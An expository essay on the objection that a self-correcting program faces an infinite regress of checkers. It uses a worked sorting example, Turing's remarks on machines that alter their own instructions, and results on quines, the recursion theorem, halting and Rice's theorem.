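# The infinite regress of self-correction in a self-aware program, as an objection to Turing

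## The argument and the terms it uses

The infinite regress of self-correction is an objection to the idea that a computer program could find and repair the faults in its own rules. Alan Turing, an English mathematician and a founder of computer science, held that a machine could examine its own program and improve it. According to the objection, a program must use rules to correct its rules, and those correcting rules may also be faulty and need correcting, so the process never ends. The objection belongs to an old family of philosophical arguments and draws on results in logic about statements and programs that refer to themselves. It has no standard formulation, but several people have put forward parts of it, mostly in passing.

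### A program that checks itself

An example is a program that sorts lists of numbers in ascending order. A rule is an instruction or principle in the program that determines what the program does in some case, and this program has three. The worker sorts the lists, the checker looks for faulty rules, and the repairer rewrites the rules that the checker reports. A rule is faulty only by some standard, and the worker's standard is that its output must contain exactly the numbers in the input, from smallest to largest.

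Suppose the worker drops repeated numbers, so that 3, 1, 3 comes out as 1, 3. The checker runs the worker on a few lists and tests whether each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. The output 1, 3 passes, so the checker has a fault too. It tests only half of the standard, which is why the worker's fault remains.

When the checker checks itself, it has to compare its verdicts with the correct ones, and the program's only way of working those out is the test that ignores missing numbers. That test finds the worker sound, which is what the checker reported. The checker therefore passes itself for the same reason that it passed the worker, and it would do so however often it ran.

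A second checker that examines the first might well catch the omission, for example by comparing how many numbers go in with how many come out. But the second checker is also a rule that may have a gap, and nothing in the program examines it. The repairer has a similar problem. If it makes a new mistake while rewriting the worker, some rule has to detect the mistake and some rule has to fix it, and the repairer is the only rule that fixes anything.

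### The premises

In general form the argument has five premises. They are a reconstruction, since no known text sets out all five.

1. A self-aware program can read its own rules.
2. It can find the faults in them.
3. It corrects those faults by means of rules, which may themselves be faulty.
4. So every correction calls for another.
5. The series of corrections has no last member, and nothing short of a last member is a corrected program.

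The conclusion is that a self-aware program either loops forever or cannot correct itself. Here "self-aware" means only that the program can read a complete description of its own rules and use it in its work. The term does not imply that the program feels or experiences anything.

An objector grants premises 1 and 2 to Turing for the sake of argument. The weak point is the step from premise 3 to premise 4. A correcting rule that may be faulty may also be sound, and a repair by a sound rule needs no further repair. The objector needs an extra assumption to conclude that every correction calls for another, for instance that a program must not rely on any rule until it has checked that rule. The argument is then about what entitles a program (or its owner) to trust a rule, whereas without the assumption it is a guess about how many faults programs have. If the sorting program has a flawless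 second checker and a working repairer, it will end up sorting correctly, even though nothing in it has established that the second checker is flawless.

### How a machine can read its own program

Premise 1 has the firmest footing of the five, though it sounds the most ambitious. Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) describes a theoretical machine that works on a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, it has a finite number of states. A fixed table lists, for each state and scanned symbol, what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a two-line table can add one to a row of strokes. If the machine scans a stroke, it moves right and stays in the same state; if it scans a blank, it prints a stroke and stops. Turing called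 the state, the symbols on the tape and the position of the scanned square at any moment the complete configuration. The machine's moves are the changes from one complete configuration to the next.

The table is a finite piece of text, so one can write it in symbols on a tape. Turing used this fact to design the universal machine, one fixed machine that takes the description of any other machine, along with that machine's input, and reproduces what the other machine would have done. Differences of hardware then matter rather little. John McCarthy (2006), one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence, wrote in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, in a discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, that if computers are all universal, they differ in their limits only by memory and speed.

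Ordinary computers follow the same principle. The program is stored in memory alongside the data, as symbols it can read and overwrite. A program that overwrites its own rules replaces itself with another program, its successor. A program need not have access to itself, however. In the same discussion, Eray Ozkural (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, imagined a robot whose programming forbids it to examine its firmware, the permanent program built into the device. Such a robot could not tell what algorithm defines it. Premise 1 is true of only some programs, but that is all the objector needs, because the dispute is about those programs.

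### Three meanings of "endless"

The phrase "correction never ends" can describe three quite different situations.

In a *regress of checkers*, each checking rule needs another rule to check it. This difficulty exists before the program runs. A real program has a finite number of rules, so the chain of checkers that starts from the worker cannot go on forever through different rules. It either ends at a rule that nothing checks or returns to an earlier rule, in which case some rules check each other in a circle. The smallest such circle is a rule that checks itself.

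In *alternating correction*, the corrections undo one another and the program cycles. Suppose the sorting program has two checkers. The first rejects any output with numbers missing, and the second rejects any output in which a number is not strictly larger than the one before it. Given 3, 1, 3, the worker produces 1, 3, 3. The second checker rejects this, so the repairer rewrites the worker to drop repeats. The worker then produces 1, 3, which the first checker rejects, so the repairer rewrites it to keep them. The program runs forever, although only two versions of the worker appear. It has no fixed point, a state that the correcting procedure leaves unchanged, because no output for that list can satisfy both checkers.

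In *endless extension*, every corrected version is better than the last but still lacks something. Suppose the worker can sort lists of up to ten numbers and each repair raises the limit by one. Each new version can then sort lists that the previous one could not, but no version can sort every list. Whether that is a failure depends on the standard. A user who never needs to sort lists of more than fifty numbers has an adequate program after forty repairs.

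Read literally, the five premises describe a regress of checkers. The phrase "loops forever" in the conclusion describes alternating correction, or perhaps endless extension. Establishing one of these does not establish the others, and much of the objection's plausibility comes from switching between them.

### When a regress is vicious

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last member, in which each element leads to or generates the next. Such a series is not always objectionable. Every natural number is followed by another, and hardly anyone considers this a problem. The claim that every event has an earlier event as its cause has the same structure, but it is hard to accept because physics gives reason to think that past time is finite and perhaps that there is a shortest interval in which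 anything can change. Whether a regress is objectionable therefore depends on what we know independently about its subject. An endless stock of checkers inside one computer is objectionable because memory is finite. An endless sequence of successors, each replacing the one before, is closer to the case of the numbers, because the successors never have to be in memory all at once.

A regress is *vicious* when the endless series prevents what it was meant to explain or achieve; otherwise it is harmless. The encyclopedia illustrates the worry with a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, the sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, nobody is short, and Anne's sugar has no original source.

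The question for self-correction is whether soundness passes from rule to rule as the sugar passes from hand to hand. Whether the worker sorts every list correctly depends on its own instructions, and once those are fixed, no fact about the checkers can change the answer. But if the only reason to rely on the worker is that the checker approved it, and the only reason to rely on the checker is that a further checker approved it, and so on, then the reason for relying on any of them is always one step away. The regress is therefore a much more serious threat to a program's claim to *know* that it is correct than to its being correct.

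Even the threat to assurance is open to dispute. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, separates two questions about an endless chain. The first is why each member has the property in question, which the next member always explains. The second is why anything in the chain has the property at all, which nothing in the chain explains. Bliss holds that the regress is vicious only for someone who demands an answer to the second question. In a chain of checking rules, each rule is justified by a further rule, but it remains unexplained why the chain as a whole deserves any trust.

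Philosophers have two standard ways to avoid the regress. Foundationalists end the series at something that needs no outside support, which in a program would be a rule that nothing checks. Coherentists let the members of the series support one another, as when a program's rules check each other in a circle. Infinitists accept the endless series, but a finite program could have one only over time, as a succession of versions.

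Turing's own papers contain both a harmless endless process and a regress that he simply stopped. In his 1936 paper, a machine computes a real number by printing its digits. Turing called a machine "circular" if it never prints more than a finite number of them, and he considered this a defect. A circle-free machine works properly and prints digits forever. Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. He asked whether the new question was worth investigating, and went ahead and investigated it, "thereby cutting short an infinite regress". That regress involves questions about questions rather than programs that repair themselves, but it shows that he was aware of the pattern and saw acting without prior certification as a legitimate way to end it.

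### Where the objection has appeared

The closest thing to a public debate on the matter was the October 2006 mailing-list discussion mentioned above. Its title refers to a 1961 argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas claimed that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that the human mind is not a Turing machine. On 2 October Ozkural, then a doctoral student of computer science in Ankara, listed five ways in which a program could be more conscious than a human being. It could know its programming precisely, keep a full trace of its execution and use it to debug itself, rewrite itself from scratch, add new senses, and switch its subsystems on and off. He called this being "self-aware at the level of its programming".

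Three days later, Apostolos Syropoulos (2006) objected in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*. He wrote that a program is a sequence of symbols and has no self-awareness. He added that a program cannot decide whether some other program will halt on a given input, "and you expect to have programs that will correct themselves?" He asked for a simple example.

Ozkural answered that knowing one's programming means only having access to those symbols. Human programmers cannot solve the halting problem either, yet they debug programs. He offered three examples. The first comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In this example, a part that reacts to the environment shares the computer's time with a reflective part that tries to improve the whole. If the program proves that reflection does not help in a simple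 environment, it can give reflection no time. The second, from *Star Trek*, is a robot that can turn off its "emotion chip" if it decides that it should. The third in effect has a worker, a checker and a repairer, though Ozkural does not use those names. When a robot's control program malfunctions in a situation it has not met before, the computer traces the execution, tests whether each segment of code works as expected, and rewrites the segments that do not.

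Syropoulos's reply of 7 October comes closest to the regress. He wrote that access to symbols is not understanding, and that debuggers are tools with which people find errors, with the person acting as an oracle (in Turing's work, a hypothetical device that supplies answers no program can compute). He then asked what makes a Gödel machine's rewrite "useful" and how the machine can decide that it has found a proof. He argued that it is difficult to decide whether something is a proof when the machine keeps rewriting its code. This is a real worry, because the rule that recognises proofs is among the rules open to change and so may change during the correction. But Syropoulos did not derive a regress from it, and his original objection rests on the halting problem, which limits what programs can find out and does not concern faulty repairers.

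His question about usefulness is arguably the better one, because without a standard there are no faults to correct. Ozkural conceded part of the point the same day, saying that automatic tools may correct simple errors, but that nobody can guess that a programmer whose code reverses a list meant to sort it. He thought this limit applied to human programmers as much as to machines. The two men then argued about whether people act as oracles in debugging, and by 10 October Syropoulos was writing about nothing else. McCarthy, whose message of 2 October had prompted Ozkural's list, had seen no logical problem as long as a thinker does not claim to guarantee answers to certain questions about itself.

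A blogger came to similar doubts while trying to build such a program. *finally srh break through* (2019) describes a program that found patterns in a matrix, and a plan to feed it the machine's own state as input. The blogger then realised that the patterns would be meaningless, because nothing would connect them to the outside world. In 2009 the same blogger had asked how a system could refer to a fault in itself, and compared it to a surgeon trying to operate on the part of his own brain that judges. According to that post, a machine that detects problems needs a stored record of what is correct to compare with its present state. The post asks how the machine could detect a fault in the mechanism that makes the comparison, which is the same problem as having the sorting program's checker check itself. It leaves the question open and does not describe an endless series of checks. More usefully,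 it suggests that a fault is always a mismatch with something outside the faulty thing, which is a much stronger objection to a sealed program than to one that can test its output against the world.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) explicitly claims that universal machines can refer to their own programs and so can contain contradictory ones, which "could lead to an infinite loop or crash". The example is a program that reads "Do not execute this program." Passamonti gives no table of states for it, so it is unclear what the machine would do. The paper's main argument is a different one. It imagines a military drone and a separate "Moral Checking Machine" that has to establish whether the drone's program will ever reach a decision, and it argues from the halting problem that no such checker can succeed in every case. This argument involves only one checker. *Why Can the Brain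 (and Not a Computer) Make Sense of the Liar Paradox?* (Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas, 2021) goes further and claims that ordinary computing machines prohibit self-reference. If that meant that a program cannot read its own code, it would contradict premise 1 and would be false of any computer that keeps programs in readable memory. But the paper is about the narrower matter of sentences such as "this statement is false".

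Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, a study of law, gives the most careful treatment of the underlying structure. It starts from H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which impose duties on people, and secondary rules, which include those governing how primary rules may change. Suber considers three possibilities for how the secondary rules themselves change. They may be immutable. They may be governed by tertiary rules, with quaternary rules above those, "to an arbitrary halt or an infinite regress". Or they may govern their own change, in which case a rule can authorise its own abolition, which looks paradoxical. Suber rejects immutability because American states have amended the amending clauses of their constitutions, and he sets the regress aside because no judge or legislator ever appeals to an infinity of rules. That leaves self-application, and he argues that a legal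 system can function despite the contradiction. The repairer is a rule of change in this sense, though a court has ways of handling a contradiction that a sorting program may lack.

*Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, states the regress explicitly for present-day machines. According to the paper, most such systems have a fixed "meta agent" that modifies a base system, so the base system can improve only within the limits of the meta agent's design. Adding another agent to improve the meta agent moves the problem up a level and leads to "an infinite regress of meta-levels". Unlike Turing's objector, the paper treats the regress as a reason *for* self-reference, and it merges the agent that does the task and the agent that improves it into one program that can edit all of itself. Merging the levels removes the need for another level above, but it does not provide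 a sound checker. In the sorting example, the checker was already part of the program it examined, and it still passed itself.

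## What Turing said about machines that change their own rules

Between 1947 and 1952, Turing made remarks about self-correction in half a dozen lectures, papers and broadcasts, mostly while answering other people's objections. He left no theory of it, so readers have to piece his position together from these remarks.

### Instructions that alter instructions

The earliest is *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer Turing had designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

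Turing agreed that computers only carry out the processes they are instructed to, since a machine that did anything else would have made a mistake. But he saw no need to give them only jobs that the user understood in every detail. He imagined a machine whose first instruction tables (his term for programs) could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, while the machine still got the results its makers wanted, but much more efficiently. He compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and felt that one would have to call it intelligent.

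The condition "if good reason arose" is important, but Turing did not explain what would count as a good reason or what part of the machine would recognise one. He knew that he had described little more than a mechanism. He said that the power to alter instructions makes learning from experience possible but "does not get us very far".

The lecture also gives a small example of a program that corrects its own results and stops. The ACE was to divide by finding reciprocals. To find 1/a, the machine starts from a guess u and calculates the error e = 1 − au, which is zero if the guess is exact. It then replaces u with u(1 + e). Since au equals 1 − e, the new error is 1 − (1 − e)(1 + e), or e², so each round squares the error. If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the guesses are 0.2, 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.24999936, and the errors are 0.2, 0.04, 0.0016 and 0.00000256.

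The machine obeys the same few instructions in every round, and Turing remarked that it seemed in danger of getting stuck in the cycle. One of his ways out was to have it construct an instruction and then obey it. The machine computes a number that is 1 if the error has fallen below 2⁻³¹ (about half a billionth) and 0 otherwise, and adds that number to the instruction at the point where the program can fork. The instruction stays the same until the number is 1, when it becomes a different instruction that leads out of the cycle, so the program ends the loop by rewriting one of its own rules. In the example this happens after four corrections.

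This has limited significance, because the program corrects a number but never changes the rule that does the correcting. That rule also needs a good enough first guess, because squaring shrinks an error only if it lies between −1 and 1. If the first guess at 1/4 is 0.6, the errors are −1.4, 1.96, 3.84 and upwards, and the cycle never ends. Nothing in the cycle tests for this. Turing's general remedy was to employ mathematicians to prove limits on the errors, because nobody could rely on a computer to have the common sense that a human calculator uses to judge how accurate an answer is.

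People would also have had to deal with faults in the ACE. Turing wanted programs to test frequently whether certain identities held, as they should if the machine was working correctly. When a test failed, the machine would stop and display a word on neon bulbs to show which test it was. But he expected computers to take over more of their operators' and programmers' work in time, because somebody can write instruction tables for a technique as soon as it becomes routine.

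*Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a discussion by Newman, Turing and colleagues that the BBC broadcast in January of that year, includes an example that comes nearer to correcting a rule. The mathematician Max Newman described a program for a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves. The program picks a White move at random and works through all its consequences. If the move fails, the machine prints that it was wrong and stops. If the move works, the machine prints it as the solution and replaces the instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. From then on it gives the solution immediately, though the programmer never knew it.

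The random choice is the worker here, the analysis is the checker, and the overwriting is the repairer. Correction ends, and ends correctly, because the checker examines every line of play and is never altered. But the time needed for such a thorough check grows quickly. Newman reckoned that a routine to analyse the whole game of chess in this way would take an hour or two to write and thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this question of time. He did not mention any further difficulty in using rules to correct rules.

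### A fixed machine with changeable rules

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing called it nonsensical but convenient to speak of a machine modifying itself. A machine in the mathematical sense is a relation between each of its configurations and the next, and that relation cannot change over time. But when a computer like the ACE overwrites its stored instructions, people naturally say that it has modified itself.

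In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing addressed an apparent paradox about learning machines. A reader might ask how a machine's rules of operation can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever its history. Turing agreed that those rules do not change over time. He resolved the paradox by saying that learning changes other, less pretentious rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which also raises puzzles about amendment.

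Suppose the sorting program's fixed rule is "Run the sorting instructions stored at place W, and if the checker rejects the result, have the repairer write new instructions at W." This rule never changes. Given the inputs, it determines every change to the instructions at W, even if nobody has worked out what those changes will be. The instructions at W apply only until the next repair. The paradox disappears because no rule both stays the same and changes.

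In a more elaborate version in Turing's paper, the machine has a complete system of logic built in. Its store holds propositions, some of which are orders, or "imperatives". The machine acts on an imperative as soon as it classes the order as well established. For example, it can derive "Do your homework now" from "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", and it then starts the homework. Other imperatives determine which logical rule it tries first, or make it avoid a method once it has proved that another is quicker. The teacher may supply some of these, and the machine may produce others itself.

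This arrangement limits the damage that a bad change can do. At each stage, a system of logic permits a great many next steps. Turing wrote that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, not a sound reasoner from a fallacious one. So if the machine rewrites only its rules about the order of steps, it may waste a great deal of time or never reach an answer, but it will not prove anything false.

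Turing did not keep to that boundary, however. Logicians exclude certain fallacies by using a hierarchy of types, which restricts what a class may contain. Turing was willing to leave this hierarchy out of the machine's logic and rely instead on an imperative, such as an order not to use a class unless it falls within one that the teacher has mentioned. He pointed out that people do not fall over every unfenced cliff, and an order to keep away from the edge can replace a fence. But the order is one of the machine's stored propositions, so if the machine lost or altered it, the machine's reasoning could become unsound as well as slow.

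### Two kinds of mistake

The 1950 paper also distinguishes two kinds of machine mistake. An *error of functioning* occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An *error of conclusion* is a false output from a machine that works as designed, such as one that repeatedly types "0 = 1". Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition have no errors of functioning, so in that sense machines never make mistakes. Errors of conclusion arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the output.

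The faults in the sorting program are of the second kind. The output 1, 3 is only a pair of digits until someone reads it as the sorted version of the list 3, 1, 3. Better hardware would not help, because it would still run the same faulty checker.

Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast by the BBC in May 1951, does not deal directly with machines that revise their own methods, but it bears on this point. He said that a machine can do only what people order it to do, and that anything else would be a mechanical fault. But the people giving the orders need not know where they will lead, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. A program could therefore rewrite itself badly without any mechanical fault. In the 1952 discussion, Turing described a similar problem for users. Besides making mistakes, machines sometimes do a slightly different calculation from the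 one the user expected, which he thought one might call a "misunderstanding". He added that devising checks on accuracy was an important part of the art of using computers.

Turing's other example of an error of conclusion matters more for the regress. A machine might draw conclusions by scientific induction, or generalising from cases, and he expected this method to go wrong occasionally. Later in the same paper he proposed that a machine could arrive at some of its own imperatives by scientific induction. Together these remarks concede premise 3, because the method that supplies the new rules is fallible. He did not regard this as a defect. He wrote that learnt processes do not give complete certainty of result, and that if they did, they could not be unlearnt.

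### The demand for infallibility

The mathematical objection Turing took most seriously was a different one, based on proofs that for certain systems of logic no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do so must sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician, according to the objection, would keep looking for new methods and ought eventually to decide. In his 1947 lecture Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of none, and mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, yet we forgive them and let them try again. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought several theorems amount to almost exactly that, but do not show how intelligent a machine may be if it isn't expected to be infallible. In his 1948 report he replied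 more briefly that the argument from Gödel's theorem assumes a machine that makes no mistakes, which intelligence does not require.

Turing gave his fullest reply in 1950. He started from his own theorem, because it is directly about machines. A machine that answers questions can be asked whether some other machine, fully described, will ever answer "Yes" to anything. If the two machines are related in a certain fairly simple way, the answer will be wrong or will never come. Turing first replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He did not want to dismiss the objection so lightly, though, and admitted that we feel superior when we catch the machine out. But he thought we give too many wrong answers ourselves to be very pleased about it, and he added that we can only triumph over one machine at a time. Some person might be cleverer than any given machine, he wrote,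 but a different machine might be "cleverer again, and so on".

That "and so on" describes an endless but harmless series, because each machine can answer a question that the one before could not, whether or not a still cleverer machine exists. (Turing had studied an endless series of stronger and stronger logical systems in his 1938 thesis.) The series of machines helps him less against the regress, because the cleverer machine is always a different machine. The passage doesn't show that a machine could turn itself into a cleverer one.

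Allowing a machine to make mistakes is also not enough to make it intelligent. A machine that answered "Yes" to every question would never fail to respond, but it would hardly be intelligent. Turing needs a machine whose mistakes lead to something better.

### Where the standard comes from

For a machine to change its own rules, Turing relied on a purpose and usually on a teacher. In 1950 he wrote that a machine can "undoubtedly" be its own subject matter, much as an equation is its subject matter while it is solving one. It could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes in its own structure. By observing the results of its behaviour, it could modify its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He expected this in the near future. Such a machine finds faults by their effects, so it does not have to read through its rules and judge whether they are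 sound, which the sorting program's checker failed to do in its own case.

In Turing's accounts, a learning machine's purpose comes from outside it. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, or some other criterion. In 1947 he had already argued that a machine must have contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, and he suggested chess because the opponent's moves provide that contact automatically. The machines in his 1948 report include networks of simple artificial neurons, connected more or less at random, which an outside agent trains by switching connections on and off. By 1950 the teacher gives signals of reward and punishment. A rewarded action becomes more likely and a punished one less likely, whatever rules inside the machine produced it. Turing noted that the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside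 the machine.

The machine could take over some of the teacher's work. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), written for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, Turing supposed that a machine would come to treat other conditions as desirable because they had constantly accompanied pleasure. It might learn to recognise certain expressions of anger as so ominous that the schoolmaster no longer had to "apply the cane". The machine would then be detecting some of its own faults. But it would be using signs learnt from the schoolmaster, so if he got angry at the wrong things, it would learn to avoid the wrong things.

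Turing came closest to discussing a machine that revises its own methods in the 1952 broadcast. He said he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation and had needed to intervene a great deal before getting any results. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, and Turing supposed that both were. He hoped for a snowball effect, in which a machine that learns particular things also learns to learn more efficiently, and he thought that if this did not happen the machine must lack something. He offered no argument that such improvements would continue.

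The philosopher Richard Braithwaite said that it is easy to build a machine that corrects itself in relation to one feature of its surroundings. People and animals can adjust to almost any feature, and their appetites and interests determine which one they attend to. He thought that a machine would need something like appetites to learn this generally. For self-correction, this means that some rule has to decide which of many possible faults is worth repairing. The appetites would supply that rule, but Braithwaite did not discuss what would happen if they were badly chosen.

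### Testing the answer

Turing's distinction between fixed and changeable rules shows that a program can change its rules without contradiction, but not that the changes are improvements. The two-checker program also has a fixed rule and changeable instructions, yet it alternates forever between keeping and dropping repeated numbers. Turing was aware of this danger, and wrote that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the complete discipline of computation, but not in a way that leads to random behaviour or "pointless repetitive loops". This describes the behaviour he wanted but gives no method for guaranteeing it. He did recommend giving a learning machine a random element, because trying possibilities at random can be a better way to search than working through them in order. A random choice might also get a program out of a cycle, but not if every available version fails one of the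 checkers.

A further difficulty arises if the unchanging rules are at fault. Suppose the checker that ignores missing numbers is part of the sorting program's fixed rule. However often the repairer rewrites the instructions at W, the checker will go on passing versions that drop repeats. Suppose instead that the checker is stored at W too, and the fixed rule is only to carry out whatever instructions W contains. Now the program can repair the checker, but it can also damage it, and the fixed rule will run a damaged checker just as it would a good one. So the fixed level either contains a standard that the program cannot correct, or it contains too little to tell a correction from a mistake.

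In practice, Turing's machines escape this regress through the teacher, who can punish a result that has passed every internal check. That works for the sorting program if the teacher can count. But Turing's homework example lists "Everything that teacher says is true" among the well-established facts, and nothing in the example tests it, so the chain of checkers ends with a teacher whose statements the machine accepts unchecked.

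Turing asserted the first of the five premises outright. He accepted the second in a limited form, since a machine can find some of its faults by observing results, but his own theorem rules out finding all of them. He also accepted the third. He denied the second half of the fifth, that only a final correction counts as success. A machine may be much better than it was and still contain faults. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect program, but it is less effective against the question of how the program or its owner could know that the latest change was an improvement.

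Turing never discussed the fourth premise, that every correction calls for another. He came closest in a passage about people. A driver has a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault makes both appear together. The driver may decide that it is safest to stop, but Turing observed that this decision may well cause some further difficulty later. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but denied that this proves people are not machines, because complete laws of nature might still govern their behaviour. His concession supports the claim that rules can be extended endlessly, since every improved set leaves some case uncovered, but not the claim that every check needs a further check. A driver who stops safely at the double signal has dealt with it, even if the rule later needs amending for another case.

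## What a program can and cannot find out about itself

Turing wrote that a machine can be its own subject matter, but he did not say how much it could learn by studying itself. The answer differs for a program's text, which is the list of its instructions, and its behaviour, which is what happens when a computer carries them out. Premise 1 of the objection is about access to the text, while premise 2 is about behaviour, because finding a fault means finding out what a rule makes the program do.

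### Does a complete self-model ever end?

Even premise 1 can look doubtful. If a program contains a complete model of itself, that model is part of the program, so it must include a model of the model, and so on without end. *Ask LW*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an argument with a friend who held that no physical system could fully understand itself, since it would have only its own resources to do so. The poster accepted the endless series, proposing a larger "co-brain" that perceives everything in the original brain, a "co-co-brain" that perceives the co-brain, and so on. The poster thought this was good enough, because we understand the natural numbers without having written them all down. A commenter replied that the series was unnecessary, since a program can print its own complete text, and the poster agreed.

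Programmers call such a program a quine. Writing one looks impossible at first. The instruction

Print "hello"

prints hello, which is shorter than the instruction, because the output lacks the word Print and the quotation marks. Moving those inside the quotation marks doesn't help, since the longer text then needs another Print and another pair of quotation marks around it. Every attempt to include the missing piece leaves a new piece missing, just as each model seemed to need a further model.

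The solution is to build the program in two parts. The first part is an instruction that uses the text after it twice:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:

The second part is a description of the first, which here is simply the same words in quotation marks. The whole program reads:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

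A computer running this program prints the quoted words once without quotation marks, which reproduces the instruction, and once with them, which reproduces the quotation. The output is the complete program. The quotation describes only the instruction, so it is shorter than the program and fits inside it. The program needs no description of the quotation because it can reproduce the quotation by copying it.

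### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own text than print it. By the recursion theorem, for any task A that a program can perform on a text and an input, there is a program R that performs A on its own text and whatever input it receives. A might be counting the instructions in the text, or searching it for a possible division by zero. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the theorem in the 1930s, and *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) gives a short proof.

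The proof uses a program F that writes other programs. Given the text of any program M, F writes the following program without running it:

1. Run M on M's own text, and call the output r.
2. Perform task A on r and the input.

Now give F its own text. F writes a program, which is the R we want:

1. Run F on F's own text, and call the output r.
2. Perform task A on r and the input.

Running F on its own text produces the text of R, so r is the text of R, and in step 2 R performs A on itself. Step 1 always finishes because F only writes text. R starts with the text of F rather than its own full text. In step 1 it uses F's text both as a program and as that program's input to compute the rest.

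The theorem holds in every general-purpose programming language. Fenner also proves a version for two programs, each of which can obtain the text of both. Two checkers can therefore examine each other's complete text without a third program to store it.

An infinite regress does appear if a program tries to learn about itself by running itself on the same input. In one of Fenner's exercises, a program's only instruction is to do this. It starts a copy, which starts another copy, and none ever finishes. A checker that tested itself by repeating the check it was in the middle of would also never finish. It could instead read its own rules or run itself on a smaller job. Fenner's program for factorials (the product of the numbers from 1 to n) runs itself on n − 1, so it stops when it reaches 0.

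The recursion theorem also implies that if a repairer accepts the text of any program and always returns the text of some program, then there is a program whose behaviour it does not change. This program obtains its own text, applies the repairer to it and runs the result, so it behaves exactly like its repaired version. The logician Hartley Rogers proved this result, and the program is called a fixed point of the repairer, although only its behaviour has to stay the same. The fixed point need not do anything useful. For example, if the repairer returns every text unaltered, the program in the proof runs itself forever. A repairer that starts from another program may also never reach the fixed point.

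### A robot that reads itself in a mirror

John Case, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, illustrates self-knowledge in *Machine Self-Reference* with a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror and a board. The robot can see its whole mechanism, or equivalently its program, in the mirror. It copies this onto the board, correcting for the mirror's reversal of left and right, and can then use the copy in its calculations. Case points out that the copy is outside the robot, so complete self-knowledge at this level requires no infinite regress.

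The copy is complete because it has to show only the robot. If it also had to show the board, the board would have to contain a picture of itself, and the infinite regress would return. Likewise, a program has all its instructions, which is different from having a running picture of everything in its memory, including the picture itself. Premise 1 requires only the instructions.

How the robot uses its self-knowledge depends on what its makers built into it. Case's student Jim Royer studied what such knowledge is good for. He showed that self-reference and the ordinary "if this, then that, else the other" can together produce every control structure (a device that determines how a program's parts work together), though neither can produce the other on its own. Self-knowledge is therefore most useful to a program that can make decisions based on what it finds.

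A program may have access to its own text and still be unable to detect a great deal about itself. In the 2006 mailing-list discussion, Syropoulos gave the example of a C compiler, which translates C programs into a form the computer can run. He wrote that in most cases the compiler cannot find the real reason for a mistake in a program's grammar, even if the compiler is itself written in C.

### Predicting whether a program will stop

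The most famous limit on working out a program's behaviour from its text is the halting theorem. Suppose somebody has written a predictor that takes the text of any program and an input, and always reports correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input.

We can then write a contrary program. It obtains its own text, as the recursion theorem allows, and runs the predictor on that text and its own input. If the predictor reports that the contrary program will stop, the contrary program loops forever. If the predictor reports that the contrary program will never stop, the contrary program stops at once. The report is false in both cases, so no such predictor can exist.

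*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the more common version, which does not need the recursion theorem. A program q takes the text of any program p and uses the predictor to find out whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If p would stop, q runs forever, and otherwise q stops. Running q on its own text gives the contradiction.

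A predictor can avoid the contradiction by never producing a report on the contrary program. The contrary program then runs forever, because it can't stop without the report, and the predictor has failed to predict this. One could also add the right answer about this one program to the predictor by hand, but that would create a new predictor, with a contrary program of its own.

### What no checker can do

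In 1953 H. G. Rice published a much broader theorem. It covers every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of this kind. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which a program can measure.

The proof works in the same way. Suppose a checker can always decide whether a program sorts every list correctly. We can then write a contrary sorter that first runs the checker on its own text. If the verdict is "sound", it returns every list in reverse order, and if the verdict is "faulty", it sorts every list correctly, so the checker is wrong either way. For any other property, we need one program that has it and one that lacks it, and the contrary program imitates whichever makes the verdict false.

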